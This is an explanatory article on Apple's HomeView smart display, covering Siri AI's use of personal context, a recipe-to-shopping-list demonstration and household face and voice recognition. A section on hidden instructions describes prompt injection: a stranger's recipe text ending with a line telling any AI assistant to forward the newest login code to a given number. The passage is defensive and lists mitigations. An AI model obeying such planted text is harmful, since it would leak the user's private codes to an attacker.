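# Personal context and household face recognition in Apple's HomeView demonstrations

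## HomeView, Siri AI and the October 2026 event

HomeView is Apple's first smart display, a small touchscreen with speakers and microphones that stays in one spot in the home and that anyone in the room can use by touch or voice. Apple announced it on October 13, 2026, at an event in New York, and put it on sale on November 13 for $299. Herrera (2026) reported in *Apple’s new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri* that Amazon and Google's early start and cheaper hardware had held Apple back in home devices, as had the poor performance of its voice assistant, Siri.

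Apple says a whole household can share HomeView while each person still gets their own messages, calendar and reminders. To do this, the device needs access to private information on people's phones, and it has to identify who is standing in front of it before showing any of that information on a shared screen. Apple demonstrated both abilities at the October event, and most of what could go wrong with HomeView comes from combining them.

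### The device

MacRumors' *Apple HomeView* (2026) gives the fullest list of specifications. The device has a 7-inch square touchscreen, four microphones, a 12-megapixel front camera and the A18 processor, which Apple first used in the iPhone 16. The camera keeps people in frame during FaceTime video calls and lets HomeView identify the person using it. The device works only when plugged in.

HomeView comes in two models, each priced at $299. The tabletop model has a domed speaker base with a hinge that tilts the screen. The wall-mounted model is only the display, has weaker sound, and comes without a power adapter or cable. It also needs a mount, and the cheapest costs $59.95, which brings the total to about $359 before the adapter and cable.

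HomeView has no App Store. Apple supplies a fixed set of apps, including Messages, Calendar, Reminders, FaceTime, Safari and the Home app for lights, locks and thermostats. Some other apps appear only while a person's iPhone is connected.

What someone can do with HomeView depends on who they are and which phone or tablet they have. A guest can play music, set a timer, check the weather, turn on the lights or ask Siri a general question. A household member whose face HomeView recognizes can also see their own messages and appointments if their paired iPhone or iPad is present and recently unlocked, according to Apple's release, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple HomeView available today* (2026). For Siri to answer questions using that material, the phone or tablet must also be new enough to support Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI models and the features that run on them. Apple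 said in its October release that people without such a device would still get Siri's general knowledge, conversational manner and help with finding music. In a family of four with only one recent iPhone, one person would therefore get what Apple demonstrated and the other three would get much less.

### Siri AI and personal context

Siri AI, the assistant inside HomeView, is a few months older than the device. Apple (2026) introduced it as a rebuilt, more conversational Siri on June 8, at its annual developer conference. Apple had been trying to improve Siri for two years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple rolls out new AI powered Siri* (2026). Developers could test Siri AI from that day, and Apple's *Newsroom* (2026) dates the public release to September 14.

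Like other chatbots, Siri AI can search the web, hold a conversation and answer follow-up questions. It can also respond to whatever is on the user's screen. The most important part for HomeView is its use of what Apple calls personal context, meaning the user's own information, such as messages, emails, photos and calendar entries. In one of Apple's examples from June, a user can't remember the name of a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. They ask Siri, which finds the message and gives the name. A web search couldn't do this because the answer exists only in that person's messages.

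To find such things quickly, the software needs a searchable index of the user's data, which Apple said works entirely on the user's device. The AI models run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests that a device can't handle alone. Herrera reported that the new Siri relies on Google's Gemini technology, but in its June announcement, Apple named only its own Apple Foundation Models.

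HomeView uses the index on each household member's iPhone rather than keeping its own, according to KSL's *Apple's HomeView brings personalized Siri to smart home* (2026), a Reuters report from the New York event. The phone therefore has to be a qualifying model, which means an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max, an iPhone 16 or anything later, and many iPhones still in use are too old. iPads with an M1 chip or newer and the most recent iPad mini also qualify.

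According to MacRumors, Siri AI can look something up in Messages or send an email, but Apple did not design it to create documents, build websites or write code. The tasks Apple demonstrated in October fit that description, as they took only a few steps.

### Delay, launch and markets

In March 2026 Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that Apple had finished HomeView's hardware months earlier but had moved the launch from spring to fall because the new Siri was behind schedule. iClarified's *Apple Delays Smart Home Display Launch Until Fall Amid Siri AI Issues* (2026) summarizes the report, which attributed the delay to performance problems in internal versions of the software. This is a reporter's account and not Apple's, but it deserves some trust because it correctly described, seven months early, a 7-inch square screen, a half-dome speaker base, a wall attachment and a display that changes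 its content when it recognizes a face. It was slightly off on the date, which it reported as a September target.

Apple took orders from the day of the announcement. Sales began on November 13 in Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, the UK and the US, and customers in South Africa could order through resellers, according to MacRumors. Siri AI on HomeView worked only in English at first, and it was still labeled "beta" on the day the device went on sale (Levytam, 2026, *Apple HomeView Smart Display Now Available for $299*).

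The European Union is the largest gap in HomeView's availability. Apple said it does not sell the device there because Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones in the EU. Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset, but HomeView depends on the phone. Charlton (2026), in *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union*, reported on the day of the event that Apple was looking for "a path forward" with the EU and had given no timeline. The device was still not on sale there on December 5.

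This stems from a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. According to Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026), Apple complains that the law would force it to open people's apps and personal data to competing assistants with too little protection. The European Commission rejects this account and says that the choice was Apple's alone. Olma (2026), in *„Welcome Apple HomeView“*, a post on a German blog about the iPhone, preferred holding the product back to selling a stripped-down version, but also observed that Apple's own design choices had in effect led to a sales ban on its hardware. That seems right, since Apple could in principle have sold Europeans a screen that plays music and controls the lights. Apple's decision to sell them nothing, like its reported decision to leave finished displays waiting for months,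 suggests that it sees little point in HomeView without Siri AI.

China is also missing from the list of markets. Apple said in June that Siri AI would not be available there while it worked through regulatory requirements, and HomeView is presumably excluded for the same reason.

### The demonstrations of October 13

A Reuters report published by KSL describes a series of demonstrations Apple ran in New York. In one, HomeView recognized a person's face, and Siri AI helped with a recipe they had received in a text message and updated a shopping list. When another member of the household stepped in, HomeView recognized the new face, switched to that person's data and used their text messages to tell them about a friend's early-morning flight. Apple set scenes like these in the rush before school and work, with family members making requests of the same device. Apple also said that HomeView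 can recognize up to six people, though the report does not describe six people taking turns with the device.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about HomeView's personal features comes from staged demonstrations, company statements, findings in software and tests by reviewers. These sources can support quite different conclusions about the same feature.

A staged demonstration shows that a feature can work under conditions its maker has picked. Apple chose the people, the messages on their phones, the wording of the requests and the room. That is normal for a product launch and no sign of bad faith, but it means the audience learned nothing about reliability. A feature that fails one time in five looks the same in a single successful run as one that never fails, and nobody in the room saw the rehearsals. Reading about the demonstration through Reuters doesn't solve this problem, because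 even a careful journalist can only report accurately what Apple chose to show.

Company statements also cover matters that no audience could observe, such as the limit of six people and Apple's assurance, in the same Reuters report, that HomeView itself stores no private data. Apple is in the best position to know whether that assurance is true, but it also has the most to gain from people believing it. Apple says that a person's iPhone must be on the same home network before HomeView can reach private data, and any owner can test this by switching off the phone's Wi-Fi. Owners cannot test where the data goes inside the chip, and Apple's description of Siri as "the world's most private digital assistant" is too vague to test.

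Software findings come from people who search Apple's code for traces of what the company is building, often before a product is public. The code can be very good evidence because Apple did not write it to persuade anybody, but errors tend to arise when people interpret it. Wccftech's *iOS 26 Code Snippets Reveal The Apple ‘HomePad’* drew on code that referred to the display by its internal name, J490, and correctly reported an A18 chip and a wide-angle front camera that follows people during calls. The article also told readers to expect Face ID, the depth-sensing system that unlocks an iPhone when its owner looks at it. HomeView has no Face ID and matches faces with its ordinary camera. Olma (2026), in *„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID*, attributed the absence to cost. The code probably did concern recognizing people by face, and someone used the best-known name for that. A reader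 who believed the article would have expected iPhone-grade security from a device that works differently.

On November 5, eight days before HomeView went on sale, *HomeView anti-spoofing gives face fakers just three strikes* (Chawake, 2026) relayed a report that the device locks a person's profile after three attempts to fool it with a fake face. Apple could have changed this rule before or after the launch. Even if the rule still applies, it describes only what HomeView does after detecting a fake, not how often it detects one.

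The last kind of evidence is tests by reviewers, who use the finished product with their own phones and messages. *Apple HomeView review* (Steele, 2026), published on November 12, the day before sales began, reports one such test. Such tests are the best evidence of the four on whether the personal features work, mainly because a reviewer has no reason to leave out the failures. They are still thin evidence, because a review covers one person's use over a limited time, perhaps in a household where only one or two people have enrolled their faces, and a reviewer with tidy messages may get better answers than most owners would. Siri AI is also labeled a beta, and Apple can change it with a software update that makes a fair criticism out of date within weeks.

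Reviews also answer some questions much better than others. If Siri can't find a message that is on the reviewer's phone, that failure is stronger evidence than a flawless run at a launch event, because it happened in the conditions Apple is selling the product for. But a reviewer who watches HomeView work perfectly for a week learns almost nothing about whether Apple could read the requests sent to its servers. On that point, readers have Apple's word and its June offer to let outside experts verify what Private Cloud Compute does with people's data.

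## The recipe demonstration: from a text message to a shopping list

Reuters described the recipe demonstration in a single sentence. Siri AI fetched the recipe from a text message, found a nearby farmers' market for missing ingredients and updated the shopping list, according to the Reuters report on KSL. The report does not include the wording of the request, the recipe, the app that held the list or the time any of this took. It is also unclear from the report whether the audience watched a working device or a film of one. TechRadar's *The whole point of Apple’s HomeView isn't replacing your iPhone*, published the next day, was based on hands-on use of HomeView, but only in Apple's demo space.

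The first step of the demonstration is much older than HomeView. MacRumors' *Apple's 2026 Smart Home Revamp* (2025) reports that when Apple first promised a Siri that could use personal context, in 2024, one of its sample requests was "Where's the recipe that Eric sent me?" Apple then failed to deliver that version of Siri. In *37 posts tagged “john-gruber”*, the programmer Simon Willison summarizes a March 2025 complaint by the Apple commentator John Gruber that the personalized Siri had appeared only in concept videos, whereas the AI features Apple had demonstrated to the press had all shipped.

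The October demonstration deserves more trust than those videos. By then Siri AI had been publicly available on iPhones for a month, and journalists had been using test versions to look for recipes in their own messages since June. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) describes a similar scene from Apple's June keynote. Apple's Justin Titi asked Siri about World Cup matches, then for dishes inspired by the two countries playing in one match, then for a recipe his daughter had sent him. He had Siri combine the results into a menu and text it to a group chat. In October Apple moved this kind of task to a shared screen and added the market and the shopping list.

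Titi made his requests one after another. The Reuters wording doesn't make clear whether the person at HomeView did the same or asked for everything in one sentence. Separate requests would have let the person steer Siri from step to step and correct it along the way. A single request would have been harder for the software, which would have had to plan the whole sequence itself.

### Six stages

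Either way, turning the spoken words into the finished list takes at least six steps. The order below is inferred from what the task requires.

| Stage | Data used | Where the data is | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | The person's spoken words | HomeView, then Apple's AI models on a device or on Private Cloud Compute | Apple documents the models; their division of labor here is an inference |
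| Searching the messages | The person's text messages | The personal search index on their iPhone | Apple showed the result and describes the index |
| Extracting the ingredients | The recipe as text, photo or link | The iPhone, or a website | Inference |
| Working out what is missing | Probably the person's own answer | Nowhere, until they say it | Inference |
| Finding a place nearby | The home's location and public listings | An online service | Apple showed the result; the choice of service is an inference |
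| Writing to the list | The missing items and the existing list | Probably Apple's Reminders app | Apple showed the result and documents Siri AI's actions in Reminders; the use of Reminders here is an inference |

The user speaks the request aloud. According to Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Unveils HomeView*, HomeView's A18 chip processes audio and video in what Apple calls Secure Exclaves, which are sealed-off parts of the chip. A language model then has to turn the words into a plan and work out whom they refer to. To search for "the recipe my sister sent", the software must first connect "my sister" with a particular person in the user's contacts.

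According to Apple's June announcement, a "system orchestrator" carries out such a plan using the index behind Spotlight, the search feature on iPhones and Macs, and the App Toolbox, which presumably holds the actions that apps make available to Siri. The announcement does not explain in detail how these parts work together.

### Finding the recipe

A search index is a record, prepared in advance, of what each of a person's messages, emails and other items contains and where it is. Software can then find an item without reading through years of conversation. The personal search index that HomeView consults on the user's iPhone is probably the Spotlight index that Apple described in June, though Reuters doesn't use that name.

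An index that only matched words would often miss a recipe, because people rarely label what they send. A friend may just write "here's that chicken thing" above a list of quantities. Siri AI can evidently make some looser matches. TechRadar's *I tried Siri AI on the iPhone, Mac and iPad* describes an Apple demonstration in which someone asked about a podcast "our sister" had recommended recently, and Siri found a casual mention of a Sherlock Holmes podcast in Messages. Apple may be using the same method as many modern search systems, which store a numerical representation of a passage's meaning so that a question and its answer can match without sharing any words.

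HomeView adds a step to this process because the screen and the messages are on different devices. It has to query the phone and get back whatever the phone finds. Kaiann Drance, who runs product marketing for Apple's home products, told Reuters that the answers are relevant "because it's coming from your iPhone". It follows that HomeView can't retrieve the recipe when the phone is out of the house.

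Apple's HomePod smart speaker already uses a phone in this way. Its Personal Requests setting lets voice commands use information from Messages, Reminders, Contacts, Calendar and Notes on the owner's iPhone or iPad, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. Siri AI adds the ability to identify an old message from a vague description.

Two journalists tried something close to this first step in June, using early test software on Apple devices other than HomeView. The Cult of Mac writer asked what he had said he would make for a group breakfast. Siri found the group chat message in which he had promised banana pancakes and a hash brown casserole. When he asked which casserole recipe the group had chosen, Siri showed it to him right away. This is quite good evidence for the retrieval step, since the messages were his own and Apple had not chosen them.

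T3's *I tried Siri AI and the new Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes a harder task: finding a Swedish aunt's marinade recipe that the reviewer's mother had sent her in 2023, as a photo, in Swedish. Siri found the right conversation, summarized it and listed two messages as sources, one of which led to the photo. Siri did not bring up the photo itself, so she had to tap the message, open the picture and then ask for a translation, which Siri did well.

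Both recipes were in Apple's own Messages app. Apple said in June that personal context covers other companies' apps only when their developers connect them to Spotlight. T3 found that the test version could not use an open WhatsApp conversation to look up a date in the calendar, and used an older message in Apple's app instead. A family that plans its dinners on WhatsApp may therefore get little from HomeView until WhatsApp's developers connect it to Spotlight.

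### What "missing" could mean

Once Siri has the recipe, it has to pick out the ingredients. This is easy when the message contains a tidy list and harder when it contains a photo of a handwritten card or only a link. Chawake (2026) reported in *Apple HomeView turns web recipes into hands-free cooking instructions* that Apple has shown HomeView doing a related task, turning web recipes into step-by-step instructions with hands-free timers. But a text from a relative usually lacks the regular format of most web recipes.

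Reuters mentions "missing ingredients" but does not explain how Siri AI knew what was missing. That would require comparing the recipe with what is in the kitchen, and Apple's examples of personal context (messages, emails, photos, notes, calendar entries) don't include a kitchen inventory.

The cook most likely told Siri which ingredients were missing. They could have looked at the recipe on the screen and said that they had everything except the tomatoes and basil. Siri AI would then only have had to remember two items from the conversation, which it can certainly do. Siri may instead have treated every ingredient as missing, or the reporter may have used "missing" to mean ingredients the cook needed to buy.

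Siri could perhaps have guessed from other data. In the T3 test, it used emailed receipts to work out a month's spending on station parking, so it might also find the receipt for an online grocery order. But a receipt only records what someone bought, and a three-week-old bottle of olive oil may be full or empty. A message saying "we're out of eggs" would be better evidence, as long as nobody had bought eggs since.

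A person could also point an iPhone at an open fridge, since Siri AI can answer questions about what the phone's camera sees. Reuters doesn't mention this, though, and HomeView's own camera faces the room. Until someone shows otherwise, it seems safest to assume that HomeView cannot tell what is in the kitchen. Buyers who conclude from the demonstration that it keeps track of groceries will probably be disappointed.

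The closest independent test supports this. The Cult of Mac writer had Siri plan a themed menu, and Siri offered to make a shopping list. He told it to create a new list in Reminders "with everything I'll need". Siri didn't check what he already had, though the request didn't call for it. The list was poor. It gave no quantities, and for Cincinnati chili it included ground beef but no beans, tomato sauce or onions. Nothing suggested that Siri had used actual recipes, so it may do better when given one, as it was in Apple's demonstration.

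### Looking for a market

The earlier steps used the person's own data, but finding a farmers' market requires public information and the home's location. Reuters does not say which source Siri used. Apple's current web page on Siri AI says it can refer to online information for up-to-date answers, and Apple's own maps service would be another obvious source. The analyst Anshel Sag told Herrera that the new Siri answers such questions directly, whereas the old one often handed them to ChatGPT or another service.

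A farmers' market makes a more interesting demonstration than a supermarket, but a supermarket would usually be more useful to a real cook. Many farmers' markets open only one or two days a week, some close for the winter, and their online listings can go out of date. Siri can find a market two miles away, but it would need much better data than most markets publish to confirm that a stall there sells fresh basil today.

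Siri AI's early record with current listings was mixed. When the Cult of Mac writer asked where the singer Alice Merton was playing live, Siri answered that she had no upcoming dates in the United States and had last performed on a European tour in March. It missed a June festival date in Germany that was listed on her website. When he asked about a specific Phoebe Bridgers show in Detroit, Siri found it and correctly distinguished the general presale from the artist's own. The Merton question was more open-ended, as is a question about nearby markets.

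### Changing the list

Siri AI controls an app through actions that the app's developer has defined in advance, which Apple calls app intents, rather than by looking at the screen and tapping buttons. An action for a shopping list might be "add an item", with blanks for the item and the name of the list. The language model picks the action and fills in the blanks, and the app makes the change.

This makes Siri AI narrower than some of its rivals. If a request falls outside the library of actions, Siri replies that it can't do it, according to *The New Siri AI*, a blog post about the test version. The post contrasts this with Claude and Codex, AI agents that will move the mouse and run commands on a Mac until the job is done. The post still describes Siri as very useful for Calendar and Reminders, because it had many actions available there and combined them far more intelligently than before.

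The list in the demonstration is most likely stored in Reminders. Apple's October release includes Reminders among the apps whose personal content HomeView can show, and Apple's page on Siri AI names it as an app in which Siri can act. T3 reported that Siri succeeded at a very similar task. It took a packing list from an email and put it into Reminders, with a note to pack when the user got back to her hotel. Siri filled in the correct hotel, which she hadn't named.

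Apple's demonstration ended with the shopping list, and the product probably goes no further. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* reports that Google's Gemini, running on a Samsung phone, took a little over two minutes to order a coffee and a donut through the delivery service DoorDash from a single voice command. Siri AI could not do the same on an iPhone because its automation was limited to Apple's own apps. HomeView offers even fewer outside apps. Voorhees noted that Apple's announcement mentioned only certain video and audio apps from other companies, and hoped for more. Someone who keeps a shopping list in a supermarket's app would have to copy the items over.

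Moving from the kitchen to the shop should work better, because Apple says that a conversation begun on HomeView continues in the Siri app on the person's other devices. A cook who finds no basil at the shop could ask Siri on an iPhone what else would work in the same recipe.

### Without a newer iPhone or iPad

A person whose phone or tablet doesn't support Apple Intelligence can't use Siri to find the soup recipe their sister sent, which was the step that made the demonstration impressive. They can still ask Siri for a tomato soup recipe from the web, and presumably for the nearest market.

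The last step, adding the items to a shopping list, is probably unavailable too. Apple's release lists "taking action across apps" among the things Siri AI does with an Apple Intelligence-enabled iPhone or iPad. HomeView can still show recognized users their Messages and Reminders, so this person could scroll back to the recipe and add the items by touch. That would take a few minutes, which is roughly the time the newer phone saves.

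### How errors add up

A task with several steps fails more often than any one of its steps. If each of the six stages works 95% of the time and fails independently of the others, all six will work about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so roughly one request in four will go wrong somewhere. At 99% per stage, the success rate is about 94%. An assistant can therefore seem excellent at single questions and still be frustrating when it has to string several together. These rates are only illustrative, and a later section covers measured results from people's homes.

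Some errors are also easier for a cook to catch than others. If Siri finds the wrong message, perhaps last year's lasagna recipe instead of this week's, the cook will notice as long as the recipe appears on the screen. Cult of Mac reported that the test version cited its sources for every question without being asked, which helps with checking. Dates seem to be a weak point. When the Cult of Mac writer asked about a dessert he had made for a party "a while back", Siri named the right dish but said he had made it six years ago instead of the month before. A request for "the recipe Mum sent last week" depends on Siri getting the date right.

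A misread ingredient is harder to spot, especially an omission. If Siri turns a tablespoon of salt into a cup, most cooks will check the recipe, but if it drops the baking powder, the list looks normal and the cook won't notice until the cake is in the oven. An outdated market listing leads to a wasted trip. Each of these mistakes can also carry over into the next step, because the list-writing stage cannot check whether the ingredients are correct.

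Mistakes in the list are usually easy to reverse, but they can affect other people. Reuters wrote that Siri "updated" lists, which suggests it changed existing ones. Siri could add milk that is already there, put the basil on the hardware-store list, or remove an item someone else still needs. If a family shares one list, the person shopping may act on a change they didn't make and can't explain.

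### Instructions hidden in a message

The failures so far have been accidental, but an attacker can also exploit the same chain of steps through prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in text that an AI system will read, and the system carries it out.

This is possible because a language model receives the developer's standing rules, the user's request and the message found by the search together as text. It is supposed to follow only the first two and treat the message as information. Models usually make this distinction, but not reliably, and a model can end up following a cleverly worded message as if it were an instruction.

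Suppose a stranger texts someone a soup recipe and adds a last line telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the newest message containing a login code to a certain number. The recipient doesn't notice that line. When they ask for the recipe a week later, the search returns the message, and the model reads the instruction along with the ingredients. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker gets the code without breaking into the phone or guessing a password.

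Willison applied this worry to Siri in March 2025, after Apple delayed the personalized version. He wrote that an assistant that can read private data, use tools and take in text from strangers was "the worst possible combination for prompt injection attacks". He had a hunch that security was behind the delay, but Bloomberg, in its later report on HomeView, blamed performance problems. His post predates Siri AI by more than a year, so his argument is about this kind of design and is not based on Apple's finished software.

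As an argument, though, it fits the recipe demonstration closely. The text messages are the private data, but strangers can also use them to reach the model, since anyone with the user's number can send one. Recipe websites and market listings add more text from strangers. With the shopping list tool Apple showed in October, injected text could at worst cause confusion and some odd purchases. But Siri AI can also send messages, as Titi showed in June by texting his menu to a group. The risk therefore depends largely on whether one request can lead Siri to read a stranger's text and then send something out without the user's approval.

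Keeping the search index on the phone does little against this threat. It protects messages from outsiders, but injected text arrives as an ordinary message and exploits access the user has already granted. The fixed library of app actions helps more, because an attacker can do less with a model limited to defined actions than with one that can run any command on a computer.

Developers of AI assistants can also train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, label that text as untrusted, or block risky combinations of actions, such as reading private messages and then writing to an unknown number. None of these defenses is complete, because attackers keep finding new wordings. The simplest defense is to make the assistant ask before it sends or deletes anything. A user who asked for a soup recipe and sees HomeView offering to text a login code to a stranger will probably say no.

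## How HomeView recognizes a household member

HomeView has to identify which of up to six people is in front of it, or determine that the person is none of them. This is harder than unlocking an iPhone by face, which only requires checking whether the face belongs to the phone's owner. The person may also be walking past HomeView instead of holding still and looking at the screen.

Apple calls the technique ambient sensing. *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a November post in which Apple defines it as using the microphone and camera to understand the surroundings and recognize an enrolled user's voice and face. It runs in the background, so users don't have to press anything to start it.

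### From a face to a name

Face recognition of this kind starts with enrollment. A person shows their face to a camera, usually from more than one angle, and a neural network turns the images into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on photos of many people until photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. Recognition depends on how close one list is to another, and the individual numbers have no simple meaning, such as the width of a nose.

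When somebody later stands in front of the device, the software finds the face in the camera image, crops and straightens it, and runs it through the network to get a fresh template. It then compares the fresh template with each stored one. A common measure is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists are the same apart from scale and falls as they diverge:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

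Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in list a, and |b| is the same for list b.

Suppose, for illustration, that a template has only three numbers. Ana's is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and Ben's is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The camera produces (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), which has a similarity of about 0.98 to Ana's template and about 0.50 to Ben's. If the software accepts anything above 0.9, it identifies the face as Ana's. A visitor whose face gives (0.5, 0.7, 0.5) scores about 0.82 against both templates, so the software classifies the visitor as unknown. Without the threshold, it would always pick the closest household member and show every guest that person's messages.

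Apple may use a different measure, but it describes the same pattern for HomeView. Recognition runs in several Secure Exclaves, which are sealed-off parts of the chip. According to MacTechNews' *Apple nennt Details zur HomeView-Personenerkennung* (2026), one exclave processes the video and passes on only data derived from it. The person recognition exclave uses the chip's AI hardware to turn this data into a face print, which it compares with those of known people. It then sends HomeView's main system an ID for the person, their position and a confidence value.

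The confidence value is more useful than a plain yes or no because Apple could require a higher value to show someone's messages than to show their favorite photos. It is unknown whether Apple does this.

### False matches and missed matches

Any face recognition system can mistake one person for another (a false match) or fail to recognize someone it should know (a missed match). Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but causes more missed ones, because bad light or a turned head can lower the score of a correct match below the threshold.

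The next table compares two settings for the same imaginary device, with six people enrolled. Each day, the family looks at it 60 times and a visitor 20 times. The error rates are invented, not measured from HomeView.

| Illustrative figures | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per comparison | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Missed matches per look | 1% | 5% |
| Missed matches per day, family | 0.6 on average | 3 on average |
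| Chance of at least one false match per day, visitor | About 11% | About 0.24% |

The software compares each look at a visitor with six templates, so twenty looks make 120 comparisons. If each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%.

On a shared display, a false match is worse than a missed one. It may show somebody another person's messages, whereas after a missed match the person presumably sees the household screen and has to step closer or try again. That is a reason to use the strict setting, but a family that runs into three failures a day will find the device irritating, and Apple needs families to buy it.

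The calculation also treats every look as independent, which makes the technology seem more accurate than it is. If a visitor resembles Ben, they will resemble him at every look, so false matches are concentrated in a few pairs of people instead of spread evenly. Those pairs are most likely to be relatives. Apple warns that Face ID is less reliable at telling apart twins, siblings who look alike and young children. HomeView's customers are largely families, so an error rate for pairs of random strangers would understate how often it confuses people.

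### Voice

HomeView can also recognize up to six voices. It uses much the same method as for faces, with a network that turns a few seconds of speech into a voice print. Voice helps when someone cooking at the stove has their back to the camera. But the recording also picks up kitchen noise, and a one-word request contains very little speech to analyze.

Messages in HomeView's software, which MacRumors (2026) published in August before the launch, give a rough idea of how voice and face recognition work together. One tells a speaker whom the device can't identify to come in front of it and ask again. Another tells someone the device hasn't seen "in a while" to repeat the request in front of the camera. It seems that a familiar voice is enough for some time after the camera has seen the person, and that HomeView then needs to see them again.

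Apple could have changed these rules before November, but at least the first one probably still applied. In early November pdfu, a pseudonymous researcher who posts on X, described how HomeView handles suspected fake faces. *Apple HomeView Anti-Spoofing Lockout Explained* (Blake, 2026) reports that an accompanying graphic showed a new message in place of the usual prompt for an unrecognized speaker to step in front of the device.

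A third message from August directs users to select themselves in Control Center and temporarily allow ambient sensing so that HomeView can verify their identity. A household can apparently turn ambient sensing off, but selecting a name doesn't by itself bring up that person's messages. Each person also seems to have a Personal Content setting that they have to turn on.

### Where HomeView keeps the templates

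HomeView stores the templates itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*, reports that when the device starts up, the person recognition exclave loads the enrolled face and voice models and an identity database from a separate secure storage exclave. HomeView discards the raw video and audio after processing them. According to the Apple post that Tsai quotes, the main operating system, apps, and Apple cannot access the data inside an exclave.

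Storing a template of someone's face is hard to reconcile with the statement, in the Reuters report on KSL, that HomeView stores no private data, because a face template is private data in any ordinary sense. The statement makes sense if it covers only data that comes from the phone, such as messages and calendars, and not the data HomeView needs to recognize people. AppleInsider's *No biometrics are needed for HomeView to show a user's personal data* (2026) needs a similar correction. Its October account emphasized the user's other Apple devices, which do matter, but Apple's November description of stored face and voice models shows that HomeView uses biometrics.

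It is less clear where the template is made. Blake reports that setting up HomeView requires an iPhone with iOS 27.2, which is compatible with two arrangements. HomeView's own camera could take the enrollment images, which would then not need to leave the device. Or the phone could take them, and either the images or the finished template would have to be sent to HomeView. The difference would matter to a family with two HomeViews, who would have to either enroll at each one or rely on Apple to copy templates between them.

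Apple is more explicit about the iPhone and iPad. According to its security documentation, the template for Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, never leaves the device, isn't sent to Apple or included in backups, and contains no identity information. HomeView can't work that way because it needs the identity database to connect each face with a particular person and their phone.

An iPhone app that uses Face ID is notified only whether the check succeeded, according to Apple's *Face ID & Privacy*, whereas HomeView's main system also receives the person's identity and position. Qureshi (2026), in *How Apple’s HomeView Keeps Your Camera and Mic Data Private*, calls these outputs tiny snippets of metadata. They are small compared with video, but a record of who was in the kitchen and when would be sensitive if anyone kept it.

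### Why an ordinary camera is weaker than Face ID

Face ID maps the geometry of the face with the TrueDepth camera, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. The camera projects infrared dots onto the face and measures how they fall, so the phone can capture the shape of the nose and cheeks even in the dark. Apple developed the face-matching networks with over a billion images, including infrared and depth images.

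HomeView's camera records only color and brightness, so the software has to infer a face's shape from shading, which changes when someone switches on a lamp. This makes it harder to tell similar people apart and to confirm that a live person is present, because an imitation can have the right colors without the right shape. Distance makes both problems worse, since a face on the far side of a kitchen takes up much less of the image than one at arm's length.

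Ordinary cameras can still do quite well. Apple's folding phone, the iPhone Duo, had no face unlocking in October, but a November test version of its software added it using the front camera. Apple puts the chance that a random person passes at 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID and 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID. According to Olma, Apple told Gizmodo that the Duo's camera unlock is about as accurate as Touch ID but lacks the same protections as either system. At that accuracy, it would produce about 20 times as many false matches as Face ID.

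The Duo's figure may not hold for HomeView, because a phone scans one owner, close up, who is trying to unlock it. HomeView's real rate could be better or considerably worse. If it were also 1 in 50,000 for each comparison, a stranger's chance of being falsely matched would be about 1 in 8,300 per look, because each look is compared with six templates. That would be good for a calendar on a kitchen counter.

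The Duo's camera unlock doesn't work in the dark and can't authorize Apple Pay or open the Passwords app. After 45 minutes of inactivity, the phone requires Touch ID again. Apple evidently considers a match from an ordinary camera good evidence of identity, but evidence that needs a stronger check from time to time.

Olma distinguishes how well a device protects biometric data from how reliably it identifies people, a difference that is easy to miss in Apple's security post. Secure Exclaves may keep Ana's face template safe from hackers without stopping HomeView from mistaking her sister for her.

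### The phone as a second check

*Here’s how HomeView’s facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026) reports that John Gruber asked Apple on the day of the event how HomeView can rely on a camera alone when other Apple products can't. Apple's representatives told him that they presume the home to be a safe space, which Gruber thought reasonable. They also said that HomeView recognizes a user, by voice or face, only if that person has a "registered personal device" that is on the home's Wi-Fi network and has been "recently unlocked".

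Gruber describes the phone as a second factor. The term comes from computer security, where a service requires two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from the user's phone, so a thief who has only one of them can't log in.

Requiring a person's phone to be on the home Wi-Fi protects anyone who has gone out with it. If a father is at work with his iPhone, HomeView won't show his messages to a relative or a stranger in the house, even if it mistakes that person for him. No improvement in face recognition could give as much protection.

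When the whole family is home in the evening, every phone is on the Wi-Fi and everyone has looked at theirs in the past few minutes. They all pass the phone check, so it can't help HomeView tell them apart. A reader commenting on *Wie funktioniert Gesichtserkennung beim HomeView* (2026), an earlier MacTechNews article, asked how the device would know whose information to show with several family members' phones nearby. Another reader correctly replied that HomeView uses voice and camera to decide, and that the phone is only an extra condition. So at the busiest time of day, only the camera and microphone protect family members' information from each other.

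When the wrong person looks at the screen, the chance that someone's data is exposed is the chance of a false match multiplied by the chance that the owner's phone meets the conditions. If a mother's phone meets them for half the day, the phone check halves her exposure over the day as a whole. But the check may not reduce her exposure at all between six and ten in the evening, when her children are most likely to be in front of the screen.

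The check is also less strict than a code sent to a phone, which someone has to enter at the time to approve the request. A phone charging upstairs can meet HomeView's condition while its owner is in the bath, because home Wi-Fi reaches the whole house and often the garden. An iPad that never leaves the living room is even weaker evidence that its owner is home, since it stays there when the owner goes out.

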